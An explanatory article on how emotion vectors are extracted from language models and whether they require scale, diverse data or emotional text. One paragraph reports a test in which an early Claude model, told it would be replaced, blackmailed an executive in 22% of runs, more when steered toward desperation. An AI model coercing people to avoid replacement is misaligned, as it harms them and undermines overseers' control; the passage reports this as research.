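# Whether emotion-like representations in language models need large scale or diverse training data

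## What an emotion vector is and how it is found

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text. As a model processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers get stronger or weaker with the emotion in the passage. For example, one pattern is strong where a character is afraid, and another where a character is proud. Researchers have found such patterns in commercial systems and in much smaller open models. It is less clear what a model needs in order to form them. They might depend on the model's size, on training with many kinds of writing, or on training with plenty of emotional language. They might also need very little of any of these, since ordinary word statistics already contain a lot of information about emotion.

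### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's open Gemma 2 models, which appear often in this literature, have a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. For each token, the model's embedding table stores one fixed list of numbers, called a vector. The vector for "cold" is the same in "a cold morning" and "a cold reply".

The entry from the embedding table becomes the starting value of the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer in turn reads this list, brings in context from earlier tokens, and adds its result to the list. After some layers, the list for "cold" in "a cold reply" is very different from the list for "cold" in "a cold morning". The model uses the final list at each position to compute probabilities for the next token. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 26 layers, while the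 largest has 46 and a residual stream 4,608 numbers wide.

Activations are the numbers that a particular text produces in the residual stream. Parameters are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed afterwards. The "2B" and "27B" in the names Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B give the number of parameters in billions. Training usually has two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model that answers as an assistant. An emotion pattern in a base model cannot come from post-training, because the base model has not yet gone through it.

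A list of 4,608 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,608 dimensions. An emotion vector is a direction in that space that separates text about one emotion from text about others. Researchers study these directions mainly with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier that they train on activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a passage is angry. If the probe also works on passages outside its training set, many conclude that the model represents anger. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) disputes that inference because fixed word vectors often support the same predictions. To test whether the model's output depends on the direction, researchers use steering, in which they add the vector to the activations while the model runs and check whether the text changes.

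### From stories to vectors

The reference point for the subject is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues extracted vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 171 emotion words, including "afraid", "blissful", "smug" and "worn out".

The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels a given emotion. Claude wrote twelve stories for every pairing of an emotion with one of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence or a traveller whose flight is late. This produced 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. In one story for "nervous",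 a player paces outside the coach's office with sweating palms, and in one for "calm", a man learns that his surprise party has been cancelled and opens the next report.

To check the stories, the authors read ten for each of thirty emotions. They did not publish the full set, but in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used the same model and prompt to generate another set of the same size. Hollowell coded 300 of the new stories by hand. The intended emotion was clear in 298, and none of the 300 used the emotion's name.

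The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at every layer. For each story, they averaged the activations over all tokens from the 50th on, because the emotion may not be apparent in the opening lines. Next, they averaged over all the stories for each emotion, which gave one list of numbers per emotion. Most of what each list contains reflects English, fiction, short paragraphs and the hundred topics rather than the emotion. All 171 lists share this material, so the researchers subtracted the grand mean, the average over all emotions, and kept the difference. Because every emotion appears with every topic equally often, whatever a topic contributes regardless of emotion cancels out.

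After the subtraction, the researchers found that text features unrelated to emotion could still move the scores. To reduce this, they ran the model on deliberately emotionless dialogues about code, facts and practical questions, and found the main directions along which activations vary in such text. They took enough of these directions to cover 50% of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, a later study of six models, Hollowell (2026) suggests that such directions mostly encode word frequency, length and formatting, but does not measure this.

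In symbols, let $h_t(s)$ be the residual stream at token $t$ of story $s$, at some chosen layer. Let $T_s$ be the number of tokens in the story and $S_e$ the set of stories for emotion $e$. The average for the emotion, and its difference from the grand mean, are

$$m_e=\frac{1}{|S_e|}\sum_{s\in S_e}\;\frac{1}{T_s-49}\sum_{t=50}^{T_s}h_t(s),\qquad u_e=m_e-\frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}m_{e'}$$

and the emotion vector is

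$$v_e=u_e-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(u_e\cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

where $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the main directions of the neutral text, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The product $u_e\cdot p_k$ measures how far $u_e$ extends along $p_k$. Subtracting exactly that much of $p_k$ leaves nothing along it. Anthropic released no code with the study, and replications differ in small ways: van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, for example, print the projection formula without the grand-mean subtraction. Unless they note otherwise, Sofroniew and colleagues use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

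### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a model's residual stream has only two numbers, and a researcher has collected stories for three emotions. The mean of the three emotions' average activations is (5, 5), and activations on neutral text vary mainly along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

| Emotion | Average activation $m_e$ | Minus grand mean $u_e$ | Extent along neutral direction | Emotion vector $v_e$ |
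|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (9, 5) | (4, 0) | 2.4 | (2.56, −1.92) |
| Fear | (3, 7) | (−2, 2) | 0.4 | (−2.24, 1.68) |
| Sadness | (3, 3) | (−2, −2) | −2.8 | (−0.32, 0.24) |

For joy, the extent is 4 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 2.4. Subtracting 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, 1.92) from (4, 0) gives (2.56, −1.92).

To use the joy vector as a probe, we scale it to length 1, which gives (0.8, −0.6), and take its dot product with the activation at a new token. A token at (8, 4) scores 6.4 − 2.4 = 4.0, and a token at (4, 7) scores −1.0. The grand mean scores 1.0, so the first token is above average for joy and the second is below. To steer the model towards joy, we add the joy vector to the activations as the model runs. This moves an activation at (5, 5) to (7.56, 3.08) and raises its joy score from 1.0 to 4.2.

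The table also shows that the cleaning nearly erased sadness, because its difference from the average happened to lie mostly along the neutral direction. With thousands of dimensions, the loss is much smaller. In Hollowell's replication on Gemma 2 27B, the projection removed 18% of the variance, and Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold with the uncleaned vectors.

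A bigger worry is that the cleaning may miss writing habits that differ from emotion to emotion. If Claude tends to write panicked characters in short, broken sentences, subtracting the grand mean won't remove that habit. The projection will remove it only if neutral dialogues happen to vary in the same way. Sofroniew and colleagues accept that their vectors probably still contain some confounds from the stories.

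### The plane of valence and arousal

Psychologists mapped emotions long before language models existed. Hollowell traces this map to Osgood's studies of word meaning in the 1950s, which found that evaluation and activity were among the main factors in people's judgments, and to the circumplex Russell published in 1980. The circumplex arranges emotions roughly in a circle, with one axis for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and another for arousal (how activated or calm it is). Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and calm, fear is unpleasant and activated, and gloom is unpleasant and calm.

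Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to see whether the 171 vectors have a similar layout. This method finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Each of these directions, called a component, accounts for a share of the total spread, or variance. For example, the invented vectors in the third column of the table are joy at (4, 0), fear at (−2, 2) and sadness at (−2, −2). The squares of the first coordinates add up to 24 and those of the second to 8, so the first component accounts for 75% of the variance and the second for 25%. The first has joy at one end and both unpleasant emotions at the other, which looks like valence. The second separates fear from sadness, which looks like arousal. The calculation uses no ratings of valence or arousal, so a researcher has to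 interpret the components afterwards by comparing them with human judgments.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first component accounts for about 27% of the variance and the second for about 14%. (These are Hollowell's figures; a caption in the original study gives 26% and 15%.) The comparison with people uses ratings that Russell and Mehrabian published in 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. An emotion's position on the first component correlates at .81 with its rated valence, and its position on the second correlates at .66 with its rated arousal, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Squaring these correlations shows that the first component accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the valence ratings, and the second for somewhat less than half of the variation in the arousal ratings. The match for arousal is also less consistent across layers, since at some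 of them arousal is a mixture of the second and third components.

Almost 60% of the variance lies outside this plane, and some of it must help distinguish emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated, so valence and arousal alone would separate them poorly. The vectors do show finer structure. Those for near-synonyms point in similar directions, and those for joy and sadness point in roughly opposite ones. A standard clustering method sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, most of them recognisable families, such as one of 25 words around hostile anger and one of nine around peaceful contentment. A few words were grouped oddly, with "amazed" placed alongside fear and "infatuated" alongside despair and shame.

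Sofroniew and colleagues treat the geometry of the emotion vectors as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model, applied to the same stories or even just to the emotion words, might produce a similar layout. If so, finding this layout in a model is little evidence of what else the model can do, which limits its use for studying the effect of model size. Van der Ben and colleagues also recovered the valence axis in two fairly small open models, so it is not unique to Claude.

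### What the vectors track and what they change

Tests on new text provide better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors over a large collection of public documents and found that each responded most strongly to passages about its own emotion. In prompts that differed only in a drug dose, fear-related vectors responded more strongly when the dose was more dangerous. When the researchers translated the vectors into the model's output vocabulary, the "sad" vector favoured tokens such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the "desperate" vector favoured "urgent" and "bankrupt".

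Steering changed the output in the expected direction. When a prompt asked how an unspecified man felt, adding an emotion vector reliably made the matching emotion word more probable. Steering also changed the behaviour of an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where it plays a company's email assistant. The assistant finds out that a new system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised that to 72%, and adding the same amount of the "calm" vector lowered it to zero.

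An emotion vector does not represent a lasting mood. It tracks whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, regardless of whose emotion it is, and its activation drops when the text moves on. The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a separate probe on dialogues in which a character's feelings could differ from their words. The probe picked the right emotion out of fifteen in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with under 7% for guessing. But it failed on ordinary documents, where the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of its training data, which would allow it to score far above chance without detecting a lasting emotional state.

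Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person experiencing an emotion and that depend on these internal representations. They leave open whether the model has subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions? (2026)* agrees that they never claimed the model feels anything, but finds only partial support for the functional claim when comparing it with how emotions work in biological systems.

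### Why predicting text might produce emotion vectors

The authors' explanation starts with pretraining, where the text is largely human writing such as fiction, conversations, news and forum posts. What people say or do next in such text often depends on what they feel. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, and a desperate character makes choices that a calm one would not. Keeping track of emotion therefore helps the model predict the next words, and training favours whatever helps prediction. Post-training then teaches the model to write the part of an assistant. Developers cannot specify the assistant's behaviour in every situation, so the model falls back on patterns of human behaviour from pretraining. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor,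 whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

Some evidence suggests that the vectors date from pretraining. On the same prompts, the emotion scores of the base model and the finished model correlated at .83 when the prompts were neutral and at .67 when they were emotionally challenging. This comparison used one set of vectors for both models, so it assumes that the directions kept their meaning through post-training. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" also yielded nearly the same vectors as dialogues between a human and an assistant, which would be surprising if post-training had built a special set for the assistant. Hollowell's replication does not rely on the directions keeping their meaning, because it found the valence axis in a base model that had never gone through post-training.

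This account of how the representations arise seems plausible, but it sets no minimum for the number of parameters or for the amount or variety of emotional text. Even a tiny model would predict text better if it could tell a frightened passage from a contented one, so the incentive exists at every size. Anthropic suggests, as a direction for future work, that developers could influence the representations by choosing pretraining text with healthier examples of emotional regulation. Hollowell reports that Sofroniew and colleagues expect the broad findings to carry over to other models and the details to vary with model family, size and training procedure. Their evidence comes from one commercial model, and they do not disclose even how many layers it has.

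## The hypotheses about size and training data

The claim that emotion representations emerge at some number of parameters is ambiguous, because "emotion representation" covers several different things and a model could have some of them without the others. At least six are worth keeping apart:

- a valence axis: the first component of a model's emotion vectors tracks valence
- affect detection: a probe can tell emotional text from neutral text
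- emotion categorisation: a probe can tell which emotion a text carries
- an arousal axis: a later component tracks arousal
- character tracking: the activations show who feels what, for example that Anna is the frightened one in "Tom frightened Anna"
- causal use: changing the representation changes the model's output to match

Experiments already show differences between some of these. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports probe results for six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. At every size, the probes easily detected that a text without keywords was emotional, but telling eight emotions apart became harder without keywords, especially for the 1B models. In the Gemma 2 family, Hollowell found that the embedding table correlated moderately with valence and almost not at all with arousal.

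Two researchers could disagree about whether the same 1B model has emotion representations because one means affect detection and finds it fully developed, while the other means categorisation of keyword-free text and finds room for improvement. Neither would have tested causal use, which requires steering. A claim about size is testable only if it names one of the six meanings, a test for it, and a passing score.

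### Why models might converge on shared representations

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for expecting model size and varied training data to matter. It argues that neural networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper isn't about emotion, but its arguments also apply to emotion-like representations.

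Huh and colleagues measure how similar two models are by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both models and calculating how much the two sets overlap. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better, although the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. They leave open whether 0.16 reflects a strong match plus noise or large remaining differences.

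They offer three reasons for convergence. First, if a best representation exists for a training objective, a bigger model has a better chance of getting near it because it can compute more functions. Second, each training example and task adds a constraint, and the more constraints there are, the fewer representations satisfy them all. Third, they suppose that deep networks' tendency towards simple solutions grows stronger with size, which narrows the choice further.

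They also work out what an idealised model would converge to. This model learns to tell pairs of items that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the dot product of two items' vectors approaches, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is how often $a$ occurs overall and $P(a\mid b)$ is how often it occurs near $b$. Suppose, with invented figures, that "grief" occurs in 1 of every 10,000 stretches of text, but in 1 of every 200 that contain "tears". The ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. A word that occurs near "grief" only as often as chance would predict scores 0. Huh and colleagues show that arranging colours by co-occurrence, in text or in images, roughly reproduces their arrangement in human perception. Emotions might behave similarly, since human judgments of them also form a simple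 map. But the proof assumes that each observation determines the underlying event exactly, and Huh and colleagues accept that real text doesn't meet this condition.

Part of the evidence for convergence has since weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider models get higher scores when there are few inputs relative to their width, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle how inputs are matched between the two models, recompute the score, and count only similarity above the shuffled level. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall layout disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

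Emotion studies need this kind of check because they compare only 21 or 171 emotions in spaces with thousands of dimensions. Hollowell ran one when mapping the emotion vectors of the 2B base model onto those of the 27B base model, and none of 10,000 shuffles matched the real fit. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on the input as well as the model, which makes capacity alone an unlikely explanation of alignment. Even a real match between two models given the same stories will be partly due to the shared input.

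### Capacity

The capacity hypothesis is that a model needs a minimum number of parameters to form emotion-like representations, however rich its training text is.

A model has limited capacity, and training fills it with whatever reduces prediction error most. The argument depends on the assumption that emotion reduces error less than spelling, grammar and topic do. If so, a small enough model would use all its capacity on those three and have none left for emotion.

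The assumption about emotion is doubtful. Feelings affect word choice throughout fiction and conversation, and a rough distinction between pleasant and unpleasant might need only one direction in the residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions even in Gemma 2 2B. The argument is more convincing for character tracking, where a model has to combine names, events and feelings across many tokens and may need several layers.

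Huh and colleagues support only a weaker claim. They argue from capacity that, given enough data, bigger models are more likely to converge. This could happen through gradual improvement, without a threshold.

A single model below the proposed size threshold that has the representation would refute the hypothesis. A small model that lacks it is much weaker evidence in favor, because the same model might have developed the representation if trained on different text. The threshold also has to be a specific number. Some minimum size must exist, since a model with ten parameters represents nothing of interest, so without a number, defenders could answer any counterexample by lowering the threshold.

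### Diversity

The diversity hypothesis is that a model needs training text from many topics, genres, registers and authors to develop emotion-like representations. Tests of it have to compare corpora with the same token count, because a broader corpus could otherwise help simply by being larger.

The reasoning follows Huh and colleagues' second argument, which is about constraints. In a narrow corpus, a model can predict the next word well enough with shortcuts. A model trained only on film reviews can learn that "tedious" and "overlong" go with low ratings without connecting either word to a customer's anger or a widow's grief. In a broad corpus, each shortcut fails somewhere, and one shared direction for displeasure becomes more efficient than a separate rule for every genre. Huh and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks, since a special-purpose system may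 do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

The assumption that narrow text contains only a narrow range of emotion is weak. Stories for small children use few words and few settings, yet their characters are frightened, jealous, proud and sorry. Such a corpus might impose most of the constraints that matter for emotion. At a fixed token count, broader data also gives the model fewer examples of each kind of text, which could hurt a small model more than the variety helps it.

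To refute the hypothesis, a researcher would need to compare two models of the same size, one trained on a narrow corpus and the other on a broad one, with the same number of tokens and the same share of emotional text in each. If both models handled emotion equally well in genres that neither had seen, breadth would not be necessary. Testing on familiar genres wouldn't settle the question, because a model can do well on those by using shortcuts.

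### Exposure

The exposure hypothesis is that emotion-like representations will form if the training data contains enough emotional text, even if that text is narrow in range. A broad web corpus would work only because it contains a lot of emotional writing. The two data hypotheses make different predictions about a model trained on encyclopedias, statutes and repair manuals, which are broad but mostly unemotional, and about one trained on romance novels, which are narrow but full of emotion.

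This hypothesis assumes that a model learns the distinctions that help it predict its training text, that emotional distinctions often help predict emotional text, and that this repetition is enough for the model to retain them. Huh and colleagues give some support for the idea that a minimum level of exposure is needed. They suggest that a representation learned from poorer input can match one learned from richer input only up to the information the two inputs share. A model whose training text never mentions fear therefore has little information from which to learn to represent it.

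One objection to the third premise is that repetition may teach the wrong thing. After training on ten thousand scenes with pounding hearts, a model may have a direction for excitement in romance novels that doesn't respond to excitement in a football report. It would then have learned a genre convention, as the diversity hypothesis predicts. Exposure to emotional text is also hard to measure. Deleting every sentence with an emotion word still leaves descriptions of slammed doors and unanswered letters, so a model that succeeds after such filtering may still have learned from emotional text.

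The hypothesis fails if a model trained on plenty of emotional text of a narrow kind cannot handle emotion in other kinds of text. If a model succeeds with almost no emotional text, exposure isn't necessary, which would favour the minimal-requirements hypothesis. Exposure and breadth could also both be necessary, in which case neither hypothesis is right as it stands.

### Minimal requirements

The fourth hypothesis is that ordinary word statistics are enough to produce the structure, so any competent language model has it. Words for similar emotions appear in similar contexts, and a model can't predict text well without learning which words occur together. The formula above makes this second claim precise for an idealised learner. Averaging a model's activations over many stories about one emotion should therefore recover the pattern, whatever else the model can do.

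Valence in the embedding table fits this hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers train the table together with all the layers above it, so a table from a model with billions of parameters could contain structure that a tiny model's table would lack. A more basic problem is that word counts ignore word order. "Tom frightened Anna" and "Anna frightened Tom" contain the same words, so word counts cannot show who is afraid. The hypothesis is therefore much more plausible for the valence axis than for character tracking, and it has no direct bearing on causal use.

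A model that predicts ordinary text well but has no valence axis would refute the hypothesis for valence. Competence has to be measured independently of emotion, for example by prediction error on general text. Otherwise a defender of the hypothesis could dismiss any counterexample by calling the model incompetent.

### Staged requirements

The staged hypothesis is that the six things have different requirements. In one version, the valence axis comes from word statistics, categorising keyword-free text requires more exposure or capacity, and character tracking requires more layers. The argument is that the six depend on different information, some of it harder to extract from text, so they should appear at different points.

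*Whether, Not Which* reports a split between detecting emotion and categorising it. The split is consistent with the two abilities developing in separate stages, but a difference in test difficulty would explain it more simply. Choosing between two options is easier than choosing among eight, so a model with one emotional signal that gradually got cleaner would pass the two-way test first and the eight-way test later. Evidence for separate stages needs tests of matched difficulty, or a case where changing the training data affects one ability but not the other.

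The hypothesis may also be too easy to confirm, since almost any set of results fits some order of stages. Researchers can test it if they fix the order in advance. A model that tracked characters' feelings but failed at affect detection would refute most sensible orders. If all six stages appeared together on matched tests, every order would be refuted.

### Why public models rarely separate the hypotheses

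Developers usually train larger models on more text, and often on broader text. Comparing an old small model with a new large one therefore changes parameters, tokens, breadth and exposure at once. Four of the five hypotheses predict that the large model will do at least as well. The fifth, minimal requirements, predicts little difference if both models are competent.

Comparing models within a family only partly isolates the effect of size. The three sizes of Gemma 2 share a tokenizer and a pretraining lineage, but Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the 2B and 9B models by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the predictions of a larger one. Hollowell notes that the distinctive features of the 27B models could therefore come from the training method as well as from size. The valence correlation barely changes from 2B to 27B, which seems to count against the capacity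 hypothesis in that range, but the small models may have acquired some of their structure from the larger model they were trained to match.

Comparisons across model families are even harder to interpret. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and reports a "maturity gradient" with size. One measure behind this gradient is the similarity between a model's activations for unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." and "Paris is the capital of France." High similarity means that the activations all point in nearly the same direction. This similarity fell as models got wider, with a rank correlation of −.88.

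Reading this as an effect of size has several problems. The models come from different developers, who used different data. Only Gemma 3 1B has an emotion geometry clearly different from the rest, and the activations of its base version became numerically unstable in the deeper half of the network. For the second measure, the spread of distances between emotion vectors, Jeong defines a large spread as a sign that a model distinguishes emotions well, yet the spread was largest in the supposedly immature base version of Gemma 3 1B and shrank with size. Lineage also seems to matter, since the closest match among the instruction-tuned models was between two Llama models, although one has 2.7 times as many parameters as the other.

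Comparing models of roughly the same size does not separate the effects of architecture, training data and post-training. Van der Ben and colleagues studied two such models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Valence peaked early in one and appeared only past the middle layers in the other, but the researchers could not attribute the difference to any one of these factors because the models differ in all three. The test stories also affected the results. In the same two models, arousal correlations reached .45 with stories written by Gemma but stayed at or below about .21 with stories written by Apertus. If two studies used different stories, readers could easily mistake such a gap for an effect of size.

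### How a test can create a threshold

Even with matched training data, an all-or-nothing score can turn gradual growth into an apparent threshold. Machine-learning researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, particularly if the change is sudden and hard to foresee. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many such jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that prediction error falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows, so that the chance of getting one token right is

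$$p(N)=\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right),\qquad c>0,\ \alpha<0$$

If an answer counts only when all $L$ of its tokens are right, and errors are independent, the score is $p(N)^L$. This stays near zero while $p$ is moderate, then climbs steeply as $p$ approaches 1.

A test of emotion categorisation could behave in the same way. In this invented example, a model passes a trial only if it labels ten passages correctly in a row:

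| Parameters | One passage right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 60% | 0.6% |
| 300 million | 70% | 2.8% |
| 1 billion | 80% | 11% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 35% |
| 10 billion | 97% | 74% |

The middle column rises steadily, but the right-hand column alone might suggest that categorisation emerges at around 3 billion parameters. With only twenty trials, the test can't register anything between zero and 5%, so the two smallest models would probably score zero.

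Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in practice. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers on arithmetic problems, the GPT-3 family's sudden gains became smooth. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

Some jumps, however, remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports sudden gains on two collections of exam questions once pretraining loss, the average prediction error, fell below a certain level. The gains remained when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists other tasks with jumps that persist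 under a different metric. It also argues that the screening formula Schaeffer and colleagues used could miss the jump in a family of models that scores 5%, 10%, 20% and then 90%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that in small models, several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jump at the same time.

A real threshold for emotion-like representations is therefore possible, but a jump on one metric is poor evidence for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the metric, data subset and prompt change, and whether a mechanism explains it. A threshold in loss would also differ from the threshold in model size that the capacity hypothesis requires. Loss falls with more training as well as with more parameters, so a small model might reach the threshold by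 training for longer.

Emotion research also uses cut-offs. Hollowell counts an emotion word as readable from its vector once it ranks among the top 10,000 of the 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The median word meets this cut-off halfway through the 27B models, in a single step, but meets stricter ones later. When Hollowell recomputed the components from 45 emotions instead of 171, all six models had arousal on the third component, with correlations of .67 to .77, and none had it on the second. All six would therefore fail a yes-or-no test for arousal on the second component.

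A test that is too easy, by contrast, hides growth. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) notes that affect detection in the six models of *Whether, Not Which* reached the maximum score of 1.000, meaning that every emotional passage scored above every neutral one. That test used only 96 passages, and its result is consistent with either no effect of size on detection or a large effect that a harder test would reveal.

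### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the predictions of each hypothesis, assuming that only one factor matters. In each of the three middle columns, one factor changes and the others, including the total number of tokens, stay fixed. The predictions apply to one of the six things at a time.

| Hypothesis | Smaller model | Narrower text | Less emotional text | Result that would refute it |
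|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Representation disappears below a fixed size, on any corpus | Little effect above the threshold | Little effect above the threshold | A model below the stated size has it |
| Diversity | Little effect | Fails in unfamiliar genres | Little effect if breadth stays the same | Models trained on narrow and broad text do equally well in unfamiliar genres |
| Exposure | Little effect | Little effect | Representation weakens or disappears | Plenty of narrow emotional text fails to produce it |
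| Minimal requirements | Little effect while the model still predicts text well | Little effect | Little effect while normal word statistics remain | A competent model lacks it |
| Staged | Harder abilities go first, such as character tracking | Differs between abilities | Differs between abilities | All six appear together on matched tests, or in an order that contradicts the stated one |

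## Telling emotion apart from style, keywords and situations

A vector extracted from stories about grief will respond to anything that those stories share and other stories lack. Grief is one such thing, but four others could produce the same scores. Researchers call these rival explanations confounds:

- lexical: the vector tracks words that name the emotion or often occur near it, such as "mourning" or "funeral"
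- stylistic: the vector tracks a manner of writing, such as slow description in short, quiet sentences
- topical: the vector tracks a subject, such as hospitals or ageing parents
- situational: the vector tracks the structure of an event, such as a loss that nobody can reverse, whatever anyone feels about it

Confounds matter when estimating how large a model must be to represent emotion, because some are probably easier to learn than emotion. A tiny model may learn which words occur at funerals long before it can identify who is grieving. If keywords are enough to pass a test, a small model can pass it without representing emotion, and any size threshold found with that test would be a threshold for learning keywords.

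### What a probe's score shows on its own

When a model represents each token with more numbers than there are training texts, a linear probe can separate those texts under almost any labelling, even a random one. Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, uses 2,048 numbers per token, while many emotion studies have only a few hundred texts. Testing the probe on new texts catches this memorisation. But a powerful probe may still learn the task itself, and the researcher may then mistake what the probe learned for something the model represents.

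The usual safeguard is a control task (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). The researcher assigns each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose, with invented figures, that one probe gets 92% on emotions and 55% on arbitrary labels, while another gets 95% and 90%. The second probe is more accurate on emotions but is much weaker evidence that the model represents them, because it could get most of that accuracy by memorising words.

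High selectivity doesn't rule out the four confounds. If the sad stories in a collection have longer sentences, a probe that detects sentence length will do well on emotion and badly on arbitrary labels. Ruling out a confound requires texts in which either the confound or the emotion appears without the other, such as sad stories with short sentences.

### Texts without emotion words

Negation is a quick way to test whether a representation tracks an emotion or only the word for it. Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts in which a user says they feel an emotion with prompts in which the user says they don't. At the emotion word, the early layers responded similarly to both, but by the late layers the response to the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. The early layers therefore seem to track the word, and researchers who read only those layers could mistake keyword detection for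 emotion.

The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that evoke an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died after fourteen years. The vectors picked out the intended emotions well. But some prompts contain strong hints. The one for guilt includes "I feel terrible", and the one for love includes "grateful".

*Whether, Not Which* removes such hints more strictly. For the paper, clinical psychologist Michael Keeman wrote 96 short vignettes, four for each combination of eight emotions and three topics. The rules barred emotion words, sentiment phrases and descriptions of inner states, so a reader has to infer the emotion from events and behaviour. In one vignette, the only sign of rage is papers scattered across a conference table after a falsified report comes to light. Keeman paired the vignettes with 96 neutral texts on the same topics and used 80 crowdsourced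 texts with explicit phrases such as "I was devastated".

Keeman ran the texts through base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Each prompt ended with "Answer:", and the probes read the activations at the colon. Their score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen emotional text ranks above a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With eight emotions, the score averages over many such comparisons, so guessing still gives 0.5. (Keeman names 12.5% as the chance level, which is right for the share of correct answers but not for AUROC.)

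The table shows the scores on the keyword-free vignettes. For the last column, the probe trained only on the keyword texts.

| Model | Emotional or neutral | Which of eight emotions | Which of eight, after training on keyword texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | .954 | .852 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | .933 | .809 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | .988 | .927 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | .981 | .925 |
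| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | .989 | .943 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 1.000 | .987 | .921 |

Affect detection peaked within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Emotion categorisation was nearly perfect on the keyword texts but fell on the vignettes, by 4.6–6.7% at 1B parameters and 1.1–1.9% at 8B and 9B. These results show that the models do more than spot emotion words.

It is less certain that the missing keywords caused the drop, because the two sets also differ in who wrote them, and only the vignettes control for topic. If the crowdsourced texts about fear often described accidents and those about joy often described weddings, a probe could have used the topic as well as the keywords to identify the emotion.

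Keeman also switched off one layer component at a time. In the 1B models, 7 to 14 of these knockouts cut accuracy by more than 20% on the vignettes, but only 1 to 4 did on the keyword texts. In the 9B models, at most 2 did on either set. Keywords seem to give small models a shortcut, so a study that compares sizes on keyword-rich text will probably make small models look more capable than they are. But switching off a layer damages everything the model does, so these experiments don't show that the affected layers are specific to emotion.

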